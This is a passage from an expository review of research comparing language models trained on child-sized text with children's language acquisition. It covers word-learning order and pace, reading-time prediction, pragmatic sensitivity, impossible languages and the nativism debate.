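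This shows that a general-purpose learner can link words to things using a small sample of one child's experience. The test covered names for visible things, not grammar, so it doesn't contradict the results from BabyLM, where most tests concern grammar or reasoning over text. The network also learned from transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from speech.

### Conversation and feedback

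In BabyLM's interaction track, a larger teacher model could correct, score or respond to the student model's output. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and generate at most another 100 million.

In the organisers' baseline, the student continued passages from the BabyLM text, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revised the continuations for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student trained on the corrected passages, then trained further to prefer each correction to its own version. The winner, BLM by Martins and colleagues, continued stories instead. A Llama teacher scored each continuation for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning trained the student to write continuations that scored higher.

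BLM barely beat the baseline on the language tests, and its score of 54.4 was a point below that of the GPT-2 trained only on the Strict text. It did better than GPT-2 on human-likeness, scoring 20.8 against 17.1. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pre-training on natural text. The student gained little even though its teacher's corrections drew on a model trained on trillions of words, an advantage no parent has.

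Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on dialogue, using 10 million words of CHILDES in groups of three consecutive turns with speaker labels. The model scored 56% on BLiMP, compared with 72% for a baseline. But it was better than the baseline at telling a child's real reply to a caregiver from a random reply of the same length, choosing correctly 64% of the time compared with 58%.

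The team then tried two ways of improving the replies. Training the model to prefer real replies over random ones raised its score on the reply test to 68%, but the test pairs were made in the same way as the training pairs, so some of that gain may come from practice at the task. The other method rewarded the model's own replies for, among other things, resembling a larger model's answer or earning a high grade from one. All four rewards left the model slightly worse at the reply test. One of the grading prompts asked for low marks for very short answers, although toddlers often give them. No method improved the grammar scores.

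The same pattern appears in other studies that Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues describe. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2025) rewarded a model for utterances that a parent would be unlikely to query. The model then produced fewer ungrammatical utterances, but its scores on BLiMP and Zorro changed little or not at all. Stöpler and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when a second model could answer a question from its summary of a passage. This changed how the first model wrote but did not raise its scores on language tests. Feedback evidently teaches a model to do what it is rewarded for, but none of these experiments shows that feedback makes up for missing text.

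### Interpreting null results

When a feature of the input makes no difference to a model, children may not need it either, or they may use it in a way the model cannot. Feng and colleagues favour the second explanation in general terms, concluding that children's efficiency comes more from how they learn than from better data. Bazin and colleagues leave both explanations open for child-directed speech. Transcripts of it may be no more informative about grammar than adult text, or children may respond to something a transcript omits, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

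Kempe, Ota and Schaeffler (2024) reviewed research on children and found that evidence for benefits of child-directed speech is largely limited to areas such as prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Transcripts do not record prosody, so a model trained on them could not show that benefit even if it is large.

A null result may also be due to the choice of test. Child-directed speech looks useless or harmful as training text if models are tested only on BLiMP, but it looks like the best text available if they are tested on frame completion. Pictures have made little difference on tests of grammar, where they should matter least, since blind children learn grammar too.

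Checking whether the same kind of learner can use the ingredient at all helps tell the explanations apart. Vong and colleagues' network could use video, which makes it less likely that pictures fail to help with grammar simply because networks cannot use them. Feng and colleagues' experiments on order did not include such a check. GPT-2 could attend to 1,024 tokens at once from the start of training, whereas a child's working memory grows. Hearing simple speech first might still help a learner whose memory grows, so the flat scores do not show that the order is useless to children.

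## How models' learning over time compares with children's

A model and a child could go through quite different stages before reaching the same vocabulary or grammar, and a test at the end of training would not show this. To compare the stages, researchers need records of what children know at many ages. They have few such records for grammar but many for vocabulary, because thousands of parents have filled in checklists of the words their children say. Most comparisons are therefore about words.

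### Dating the point at which a model learns a word

The usual checklist is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, which lists several hundred words that young children commonly learn. Researchers define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it, according to their parents. A model has no such moment, so Chang and Bergen read one off its surprisal:

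1. Collect up to 512 passages that contain the word and that the model has not trained on.
2. At about 200 points during training, average the model's surprisal at the word over those passages.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the averages.
4. Find where the curve crosses the halfway mark between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model ever reaches for that word.

The training step at the crossing is the model's age of acquisition for the word. In one model, a random guess had a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and the lowest surprisal for "for" was 4.4 bits. The model therefore counted as having learned "for" when the word's surprisal fell below about 9.7 bits.

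They applied this to 611 checklist words and four models: GPT-2, BERT, an LSTM that reads left to right, and one that reads in both directions. They trained all four on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. The table shows how a word's properties affected when models and American children learned it.

| Property of the word | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier, but frequency alone explains 1% of the variation | Earlier, and frequency alone explains 91% to 94% |
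| More concrete | Earlier | No effect |
| Longer | Later | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later, except in the left-to-right LSTM |
| Word class | Nouns first, function words such as "if" last | In the left-to-right models, verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words |

The first words that all the models learned included "a", "and", "of" and "the". The last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "quack". Children's first words include "mommy", "ball" and "woof". Children learn "if" late, although it is more frequent in speech to them than 90% of the words on the checklist.

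Some of this contrast comes from the choice of text, since words like "popsicle" are rare in Wikipedia. Some of it comes from comparing the words children say with the words models predict. A child who can say only one word at a time has little use for "the", and might understand it long before saying it. Neither point explains why concreteness made no difference to the models. The likelier reason is that children can see the things that concrete words name, such as a ball, while the models had only text.

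The models also went through stages. Early in training, their predictions moved towards the raw frequency of each word, whatever the context. "Lollipop" is so rare that this made their predictions of it worse than random guessing. The models then came close to the probabilities found by counting pairs of neighbouring words, and only later used more of the context.

### Nine ways of measuring word knowledge

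Surprisal in passages where a word belongs doesn't test whether a model knows where the word doesn't fit. A model that expected "dog" everywhere would do well on this measure. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, therefore tracked nine measures, which they call distributional signatures. They computed three measures for each of three groups of contexts, which were those where the word occurs, those where it doesn't, and both together. The three measures were the model's average surprisal at the word over contexts from real text, the same average weighted by how likely the model itself finds each context, and the distance between the model's log-probabilities and those of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 8B.

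Some of these measures rise and fall during training, so they have no meaningful halfway mark. The team instead counted a word as learned once its measure settled near a stable value. They trained GPT-2 models on 29 million tokens of CHILDES, on the 100-million-word BabyLM text, and on 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and subtitles, and compared when the models learned 305 words with parents' reports.

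The strongest of the 27 correlations between the models' and the children's ages of acquisition was 0.31, which means that the two orders share less than a tenth of their variation. Some of the correlations were negative. In the models trained on the largest text, word frequency alone explained 61% of the variation in Chang and Bergen's original measure. In children it explained 0.4%, while concreteness explained 26% and word class 20%. The models tended to learn abstract words before concrete ones.

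Training on speech to children, from CHILDES, did not help the models learn more like children. The models trained on the BabyLM text came closest to children on some measures, but the texts differ so much in size that Ficarra and colleagues cannot separate the effect of content from that of amount. Under strict settings, up to half the words in the CHILDES models never settled.

Most pairs of the nine measures were also weakly or negatively correlated, so it may make little sense to ask when a model learned a word without saying what counts as knowing it. But the mismatch with children appeared under every measure. Ficarra and colleagues point to work by Zhuang and colleagues in which models that also learned from images followed more human-like paths. This fits the idea that what children see affects which words they learn first.

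In 2023, BabyLM offered a differently designed word-learning test, but only seven teams used it, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

### Accelerating returns in children

The order in which children learn words is one part of the path, and the pace is another. In his 2026 paper, Frank asked whether children and models get more out of each additional word they hear as they go along. He started from a common picture of word learning, in which every word is a bucket and every time a child hears the word a drop falls into it. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. The model he fitted gives the odds that child *i* says word *j* at age *t*:

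log odds = ξᵢ + κᵢ · log(t / a₀) + log H − δⱼ

δⱼ is the difficulty of the word, or the size of its bucket, and ξᵢ is how efficiently the child learns. H is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365, and a₀ is a reference age of 18 months. The exponent κᵢ (kappa) describes how fast learning builds up with age. If κᵢ is 1, all drops are the same size, and the amount a child has learned is proportional to the time spent listening. If κᵢ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

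Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a word by 2 to the power κ, which is 2 if κ is 1 and 1,024 if κ is 10. The table starts with a word that 5% of children say at 15 months. Frank computed a matching exponent for language models, so the table's percentages also apply to a model whose surprisal at a word, after 6 million words of text, has fallen by 5% of the total it will eventually fall.

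| Child's age | Model's text | κ = 1 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 6 million words | 5% | 5% |
| 20 months | 8 million words | 7% | 48% |
| 30 months | 12 million words | 10% | 98% |
| 60 months | 24 million words | 17% | over 99.9% |

Taken literally, a κ of 10 also means that a month of listening at 30 months adds 512 times as much as a month at 15 months, because the rate of accumulation is proportional to age raised to the power κ − 1.

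Frank fitted the formula to five sets of checklists, three from American children and one each from Norwegian and Japanese children. The data cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Each child had at least three checklists, because one isn't enough to tell an efficient learner from an accelerating one. Average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and the fitted distribution implied that κ is above 1 for 99.5% of children. With κ fixed at 1, the formula fit far worse and implied that children learn the checklist words at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years.

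He also estimated how often children had heard each word by the time half of them said it, and the number fell steeply for words learned later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The pattern is clear for nouns, where age of acquisition explains 38% of the variation in exposures, but weak for verbs, adjectives and function words, where it explains at most 13%.

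### Constant returns in models

Frank estimated κ for language models by fitting S-shaped curves to their surprisal at 609 checklist words, as Chang and Bergen had done, and taking the steepness of each curve. He trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of CHILDES, which approximates what a child hears by age three. One set of curves tracked surprisal as models trained on the whole text several times. Because children don't hear all their input over again, he also trained separate models on 18 nested samples, from 0.5 million words to all 24 million, with ten models for each size.

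Both methods gave a κ of about 1. The median across words was 1.16, and half of the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46. Chang and Bergen's four models, which trained on far more text, mostly books, gave similar values. Frank also fitted the same kind of curve to the share of children not yet saying each word. The medians were between 6 and 10 before he corrected for averaging over children, and close to his main estimates afterwards.

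He also compared how much each new stretch of text helps. For the models, average surprisal L at the checklist words after D words of text followed a standard scaling law:

L = E + B · D^(−β)

E is the surprisal that no amount of text would remove, and β was about 0.32. Each doubling of the text therefore removes about a fifth of the surprisal above E, whether the model has read 1 million words or 12 million. By an equivalent measure, the share that children gain from each proportional increase in input keeps rising.

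Wilcox and colleagues found no acceleration in grammar learning either. They retrained LTG-BERT, the design behind the first BabyLM winner, and its BLiMP score rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The model was trained repeatedly on the same text, so the slowdown could partly reflect a lack of new material.

Part of the gap in κ may come from what the two curves measure. The children's curve shows how many children have started saying a word, while the model's curve shows a quantity that falls gradually. Counting children who have passed a threshold makes a curve steeper. Suppose a child says a word after hearing it 100 times, each hearing contributes equally, and the hearings come at random but at a steady rate. The hundredth hearing then arrives at a fairly predictable age, so the probability that the child says the word climbs from near 0 to near 1 within a few months. Frank's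 formula would give this child a κ of about 16, although the child's learning never sped up. His estimates of exposure are better evidence of acceleration, because they depend on when children learn a word and very little on how steep the curve is.

If children's learning does accelerate, there are two obvious reasons. Memory and the speed of recognising words improve a great deal in the first three years, so an older child may get more from each sentence. Children also use the language they already know to learn more, for example by guessing that an unfamiliar word names the one object in view whose name they don't know. But Frank cites an earlier simulation study in which known words that helped with new ones changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not by themselves produce acceleration. He doubts that changes in the speech children hear explain the acceleration, since parents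 don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and ordering text from simple to complex has not helped models.

A language model in ordinary pre-training has no equivalent of a maturing brain. Large models can learn a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but only models trained on far more text than a child hears have shown this ability. Frank therefore proposes the acceleration of children's learning as one possible explanation for why they need so much less language than models.

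He acknowledges the study's limits. Parents' reports reflect both vocabulary and how readily a child talks, so a general improvement in speaking would look like faster word learning. The case for acceleration depends on which formula best fits the records, and nobody has changed a child's learning conditions to see whether κ changes. The study also provides little evidence about individual children. For Norwegian children with six or more checklists, giving each child a separate κ predicted the last checklist no better than using a shared κ, even with data from five earlier checklists.

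### How much text makes a model predict like a reader

Adults' reading times give another way to find the point in training at which a model most resembles people. Readers slow down at unexpected words, and each extra unit of surprisal adds roughly the same amount of time. Researchers measure reading times by tracking eye movements or having people press a key to reveal each word. As in BabyLM's reading-time test, they then check how much a model's surprisal improves predictions of those times based on simpler factors such as word length.

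For years, language models that were better at guessing the next word also generally predicted people's reading times better. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, from 2020, found this pattern across more than two dozen models with different designs and amounts of training data. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the reverse.

In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested how well eight causal language models predicted human reading times at different stages of training. The models, called Pythia, had 70 million to 12 billion parameters and had read the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Their developers had saved copies throughout training. The reading data came from 181 people reading ten stories and ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. Most of the models predicted reading times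 best after about 2 billion tokens and then got worse. At about 2 billion tokens, size made no consistent difference, but after all 300 billion, every larger model predicted reading times less well than the next smaller one.

The peak's position is approximate because the nearest saved copies come at about 1 billion and 4 billion tokens. Even so, 2 billion tokens is about 1.5 billion words, which would take a child in the Denver recordings more than 300 years to hear. Very small models also did worse than larger ones after enough training.

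Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute large models' underestimates of human reading times to two kinds of memory. First, large models store facts that most readers never learned. A model trained on trillions of words predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't, and larger models underestimate reading times most at names like this one. Second, models keep an exact record of the text they are processing. When a passage repeats, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, whereas people speed up much less.

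This second kind of memory can make a model better at grammar than a person. People often miss the error in "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" interferes with "keys", but transformers make this mistake much less often. People also stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, while large models predict only mild difficulty. A high score on subject-verb agreement can therefore go with less human-like processing. In several studies that Oh and Linzen cite, models matched reading times better when researchers weakened their access to earlier words, for instance by adding attention to recent words, though one study's results conflict with this.

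Wilcox and colleagues, who include several BabyLM organisers, conclude that in practice smaller models trained on less text suit this research best. The evidence favours them over the largest models, but it doesn't show that child-scale text is the best amount. The first BabyLM round did not test reading times, and Oh and Linzen say it is still unknown whether training on the BabyLM text fixes either memory problem. Oh and Schuler's curve can't show what amount is best, because their models read each text only once. The copy that had read about 100 million words had trained for only about 64 steps, whereas the first BabyLM round's baseline models went over that much text 20 times.

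Later work has complicated the picture without overturning it:

- *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out the simplest objection, that large models had already read the test passages during training.
- *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports the best match from models whose predictions resemble counts of short word sequences. Chang and Bergen's models passed through a stage like this early in training, which may be why the match peaks early.
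- *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) trained Chinese models of several sizes. On two collections of reading data the match peaked early and then declined, most steeply for the largest models. On the third, the only one based on a story, larger models did better.
- *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) argues that the trouble lies in the last layer. Predictions taken from the inner layers of larger models match both reading behaviour and brain recordings better.

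If the inner layers of a large model behave like a human reader, the extra training text may have left the human-like predictions in place and added sharper ones. That would weaken the case for using small models to study reading, but not for using them to study acquisition, where the aim is to learn from about as much text as a child hears.

### Learning what a reply implies

Children also learn to notice when someone answers oddly. Paul Grice proposed norms of conversation, which he called maxims, such as being clear and giving as much information as needed. If Ann asks where her shoes are and her brother says "Somewhere on Earth", his reply is true and grammatical but breaks the maxim of giving enough information, so Ann may conclude that he is teasing her.

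*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell replies that follow a Gricean maxim from replies that break it. The test is based on a 1996 study by Surian and colleagues of children's sensitivity to such violations. Even the models trained on up to 100 million tokens did worse than children and a much larger model. 100 million tokens is about 75 million words, which a child would take some 16 years to hear at the Denver rate, so the children did better with far less language.

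This is a different kind of gap from the one in grammar, where the best BabyLM models come within a few points of adults on BLiMP. It is consistent with the results from training on dialogue alone, which made a small model only slightly better at recognising a child's real reply. The size of the gap is uncertain because the children took part in an experiment with people, while the models had only text. A child can also hear a teasing tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

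## Whether the results bear on human language acquisition

Models trained on child-scale text learn a good deal of grammar, but they do no better than chance on yes/no questions with two auxiliaries, and they learn words at a steady rate while children seem to speed up. Researchers disagree about whether such findings reveal anything about children, partly because models are used in two ways, which Bazin and colleagues distinguish. A model can be a proof of concept, showing that some learner can acquire language without innate grammar. It can also be an attempt to reverse-engineer the child, in which case it must work roughly as a child does. Some objections rule out the second use but not the first.

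### What a successful model could prove

In the 13th century, the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II reportedly kept children from hearing any language to find out which language they knew from birth. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, begin with this story because researchers can now withhold almost anything from a model without hurting anyone.

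They divide a learner's situation into its innate biases and its environment. An advantage is anything in either part that makes the learner more likely to acquire some piece of grammar. To find out whether people need a particular advantage, researchers take it away from a model and check whether the model still learns. In their example, researchers would delete every sentence with clauses nested three deep, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", from the training text and then test whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live" in that sentence. If it does, a learner can get this agreement right without hearing a sentence of that kind.

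The conclusion carries over to children only if the model has no other advantage that children lack. It can still hold if the model lacks advantages that children have, such as seeing what people are talking about, because those could only have made the task easier. This is why Warstadt and Bowman think a model's success is more informative than its failure. A model may fail because it lacked sights, sounds or conversation, and researchers can rule that out only by giving it everything a child has, which is much harder than taking advantages away from it.

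Nativists have also tried to use networks as evidence. Lan and colleagues point out that linguists have always struggled to say which conclusions a child's input justifies, and that networks offer a way to find out. But a network's failure on parasitic gaps shows only that the text was not enough for that network.

Even a model that learned language perfectly from as much text as a child hears could not show that children lack innate grammar. A bias may be inborn even if learners can do without it, because being born with useful knowledge is an advantage over having to acquire it. The model's success could only remove one reason for believing in innate grammar, the poverty of the stimulus argument that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone.

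The table compares what such a proof needs with what the child-scale experiments have achieved.

| What the proof needs | Child-scale experiments so far |
|---|---|
| No more words than a child hears | Holds at 10 to 30 million words, if repeated passes don't count |
| No easier input than speech | Fails: text has spaces and punctuation, and much of it is edited writing |
| No better short-term memory | Fails: a transformer can look back at hundreds of earlier words exactly |
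| No built-in grammar | Probably holds, but nobody can measure it |
| Success on the disputed rule | Holds for some islands and partly for binding, but not for questions |

The second condition may matter a great deal. Warstadt and Bowman report that the best models trained on audio scored 58% on a spoken version of BLiMP, while RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words of text scored nearly 80%. The gap is partly because audio models were at an earlier stage of development, but it also suggests that having words already separated helps text models substantially.

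The fourth condition is harder to check. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) observes that researchers who draw conclusions about nature and nurture from deep networks invariably treat the networks as blank slates. Warstadt and Bowman answer that no learner is blank and that empiricists don't claim children are. The network only has to lack biases specific to language, and its general biases must be no more helpful than a child's. They define the innate advantage of a learner L as

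A(L, H\*) = Σ P(e), summed over every environment e for which L(e) is in H\*

Here P(e) is the probability of growing up in environment e, L(e) is the grammar the learner acquires there, and H\* is the set of grammars that would count as a native speaker's. If there are ten equally likely childhoods, a learner that acquires a grammar from H\* in nine of them has an advantage of 0.9.

The definition is clear, but nobody can apply it to people. Researchers would have to know what grammar children would acquire without some kind of evidence, which is what they wanted to find out from the model. Warstadt and Bowman therefore rely on a judgement that, before any exposure to language, an infant probably favours the right generalisations more than a randomly initialised transformer does. They support it with experiments in which networks with no prior training were trained only on examples that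 fit both rules for forming questions, and did not settle on the main-clause rule. This is good evidence that transformers have no built-in preference for that rule, but weaker evidence about other rules.

Large and small models therefore each provide part of the proof. Large models provide what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an "empiricist existence proof" that a statistical learner can acquire syntactic rules without innate grammar, but they need far more text than a child hears. Small models train on roughly as many words as a child hears, and their strongest evidence is that they handled the island formed by clauses beginning with "after" well above chance, with no direct evidence.

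### Whether language models refute Chomsky

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. This claim goes well beyond the existence proof, because it rejects the symbolic rules of generative grammar as well as their innateness. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes the reasoning behind this position, which is that linguists' theories were useless, or worse, for building the only machines that use language as people do, so the theory of language should start again from large neural networks. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything titled a 2024 paper "Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics".

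Failed predictions are the best support for this view. In 2011 Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could ever be much more powerful than programs that count pairs of neighbouring words. In 2015 Everaert and colleagues held that no statistical method could tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structures. Networks have since learned a good deal about long-distance dependencies of this kind.

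Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied to Piantadosi in 2023 with "Why linguistics will thrive in the 21st century". Futrell and Mahowald sum up the paper's objection by saying that an ornithologist gains little from studying jet engines, although engines and wings both make flight possible. The objection is stronger because language models get far more input than children do. Chomsky's puzzle was how children learn so much from so little, and a model trained on text equivalent to several hundred thousand years of speech doesn't solve it.

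Futrell and Mahowald reject both extremes. They consider the structures linguists describe to be "real patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict human behaviour from the motion of atoms but had no concept of belief or desire. Even with perfect predictions, they would miss that someone is walking to a café because she wants coffee. Similarly, a full description of a network's weights would be a poor substitute for the statement that a verb agrees with its subject.

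Their case against the traditional view of innate grammar is about what kind of bias a learner needs, since both sides accept that it needs one. Generative linguists took the bias to be a hard limit on the grammars a child can consider. They used that limit to explain both how children learn from poor data and why human languages resemble each other. Statistical theory seemed to support them, because it predicted that an unrestricted learner would memorise its examples.

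Deep learning contradicted that expectation. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises as it begins to memorise its training data, and then often falls again once it has more than enough parameters to memorise all of it. Researchers call this double descent. Large networks evidently have a soft bias towards simple solutions, although they can represent complicated ones. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a learner does not need hard limits to generalise, and that children's biases, even if innate and specific to language, could be soft too.

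This is a good argument against the claim that hard limits are logically necessary, but it is less clear that it describes learning from only as much text as a child hears. When trained on 10 million words, standard transformers above a modest size did worse on grammar, so the benefits of size that Futrell and Mahowald rely on are not guaranteed with so little text.

They concede that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is "still alive" because networks do not learn from the amount and kind of data that children get. Bazin and colleagues nevertheless cite them among those who think language models have refuted the argument, which doesn't fit this passage.

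Futrell and Mahowald also argue that the burden of proof is on nativists. Nobody has built a learner with innate grammar that acquires a language from a child's input as well as neural networks do from theirs. Adding sentence structure to networks has made them somewhat more data-efficient, but still far less so than children. The mixed results of guiding attention with sentence trees support the same conclusion. But a few failed engineering attempts are weak evidence about evolution, which might have supplied a kind of structure that nobody has tried.

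The journal published 25 commentaries with the article. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, is among the most supportive. He thinks that accepting that the models have learned to use language could lead to breakthroughs, but that linguists may have to give up long-held ideas about how to evaluate knowledge of language. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal theory explains both the character of human languages and the path of children's learning better than the models do. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call the article's centrism an illusion.

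Rawski and Heinz also question the contrast between hard and soft limits, because every learner can consider only computable hypotheses, which is a hard limit. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that counting this as a hard limit makes the distinction trivial. For them, the surprise was that the outer limit of what a network can represent affects what it learns so little, compared with its preferences inside that limit.

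Several commentators ask for research closer to children's circumstances. Wilcox and Newport want models trained on "human-sized data", and McDermott-Hinman and Feiman stress how differently models and children develop. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this work matters, and say it would be informative if some structures turned out to be unlearnable from human-scale data. But they resist the assumption that today's limits are permanent. In 1988, for example, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked an early network that learned the English past tense, and much of their criticism concerned "Wickelphones", an awkward way of coding a word's sounds. That criticism was right, but later networks coded sounds differently.

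That history is a reason to keep experimenting. It does not help anyone decide what the current experiments prove.

### Matching behaviour and matching mechanism

A network could give the same answers as a child but reach them in a completely different way. Bazin and colleagues base this argument on a 2023 paper by Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin. If a model performs the same computation as a person, its behaviour should match the person's. A mismatch is evidence against the model, but a match doesn't prove that the computation is the same, because a pocket calculator and a schoolchild can both answer 56 to 7 × 8 using different methods.

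Philip Resnik raises a similar objection in his commentary, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a mind: the problem it solves, the steps it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Language models might match people at the first level without providing any evidence about the other two. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He also notes that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

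Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than that. They appeal to the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2021. According to this principle, harder problems have fewer solutions, so different systems that solve them will tend to resemble each other. Sorting a list of numbers is easy, and there are scores of methods for it. Vision is hard, and a network trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors in its early layers, while its later layers came to resemble later stages of the primate visual system. Resnik doubts that language is like vision, because he thinks language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sounds, syntax and meaning together.

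If the principle is right, it supports studying large models more than small ones, because it concerns systems that have solved the problem, and models trained on a child's amount of text have not. Those models also fail in ways that children don't. For example, Yedetore and colleagues' networks preferred questions that children almost never produce. Large models come closer to adult grammar, but they differ from people in other ways, such as their exact memory for the text in front of them.

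The objection is weaker against the existence proof. If even one learner without innate grammar acquires a rule from the input a child gets, then the rule can be learned that way, however the learner works inside. The mechanism matters only if the model succeeds by means a child does not have. For example, the proof would fail if a transformer mastered the binding rules by consulting a perfect record of the last thousand words, because children have no such record.

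### Languages that no child learns

A theory of language acquisition should also help explain why human languages are alike. No known language forms the past tense by reversing the sentence, for example, and linguists often attribute such gaps to what children can learn. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model would learn any pattern, its success with English explains nothing. Futrell and Mahowald compare this objection to the one against Ptolemy's epicycles, the system of circles upon circles he used to describe the motions of the planets. Enough circles can reproduce any path, so the fact that they fit the planets' paths did not explain why planets move as they do.

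Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by training GPT-2 models on versions of the BabyLM text they had altered by rule. They trained five models on each version, each from a different random starting point. The table applies several of their rules to an invented sentence, treating each word and the full stop as one token. S marks a singular verb, and R is a marker the team inserted at a random point.

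| Alteration | "Ann feeds the small brown dogs twice daily." | How well GPT-2 learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | dogs the daily Ann . brown feeds twice small | Worst |
| Arbitrary order, fixed for each sentence length | brown . Ann twice the daily feeds small dogs | Next worst |
| Fixed reordering within every three tokens | the Ann feeds dogs small brown . twice daily | Close to English |
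| Every other token first, then the rest | Ann the brown twice . feeds small dogs daily | Close to English |
| Whole sentence reversed | . daily twice dogs R brown small the feeds Ann | Fairly close to its control |
| Verb marker four words late | Ann feed the small brown dogs S twice daily . | Very close to its control |

The controls for the last two rows were English with a randomly placed R, and English with the marker directly after the verb, as in "Ann feed S the small brown dogs". The team measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprisal per token, with surprisal measured in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The control had the lowest perplexity in every group, so GPT-2 did not learn all the languages equally well.

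The random shuffle is poor evidence for this conclusion because it destroys the information in the word order, which would make the text harder for any learner to predict. The other alterations are reversible, so a perfect predictor would give each altered sentence the same probability as the original. A gap between one of these languages and its control therefore reflects what is easy for GPT-2.

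Unfortunately, the perplexity gaps were largest for languages that nobody would propose as human and smallest for the rule that linguists care about most. Generative linguists hold that no grammar counts words, yet a rule that placed a marker four words from the verb hardly raised perplexity. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at the marker itself. The control model had the lowest surprisal there throughout training, and the highest when the marker was missing. GPT-2 learned a rule that counted tokens more easily than one that counted words, but that distinction doesn't apply to a child.

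They also looked inside the models by giving each one two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They copied part of the internal state from one run into the other and checked whether the predicted marker changed. All three models tracked the subject in the same way, whether the marker came immediately or four places later. The control reached nearly 100% on this test sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. GPT-2 can therefore learn a counting rule using much the same mechanism as the control, only a little more slowly.

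In their commentary, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell claimed that only two of the impossible languages had proved harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, both co-authors of Kallini's, reply that all of them had. Mitchell and Bowers showed in 2020 that recurrent networks trained on reversed sentences or scrambled vocabularies could still do well on subject-verb agreement. That result is compatible with impossible languages being harder than English, since a learner can find one language easier and still learn the other.

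A preference for English may not help much with the disputed rules in any case. Kallini and colleagues attribute it to information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. People say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box" because boxes are often brown. Most of the alterations separate such words, and moving a marker four places from its verb also puts it further from what predicts it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 has trouble with counting or only with distance. The question rule, by contrast, requires a learner to ignore the nearest auxiliary in favour of one further away.

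Futrell and Mahowald question the standard, writing that the evidence for hard limits on what people can learn is scarce and ambiguous. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned a version of Italian with impossible rules about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. In a 1993 study, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages apparently learned two kinds of impossible rule but failed on a third that involved counting words. Neither study shows what a two-year-old would do, though, because adults in a laboratory can treat a rule as a puzzle. Futrell and Mahowald prefer the approach of Kallini and Christopher Potts, who ask in their commentary what the pattern of a model's successes and failures reveals about the biases that help with language.

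### Plausible corpora and human-level scores

Bazin and colleagues set aside the theoretical dispute and ask what the small-model studies have delivered. Researchers call their texts developmentally plausible, but they have no agreed standard for this. Transcribed speech makes up none of the text in Zhang and colleagues' models, about 19% of GPT-BERT's, three quarters of Yang and colleagues' and all of Yedetore and colleagues'. Even CHILDES includes a significant amount of the children's own speech, as well as what they hear. Nor does anyone know how to weigh the sources. A child probably learns less from a word on television than from the same word spoken by a parent who is pointing at something.

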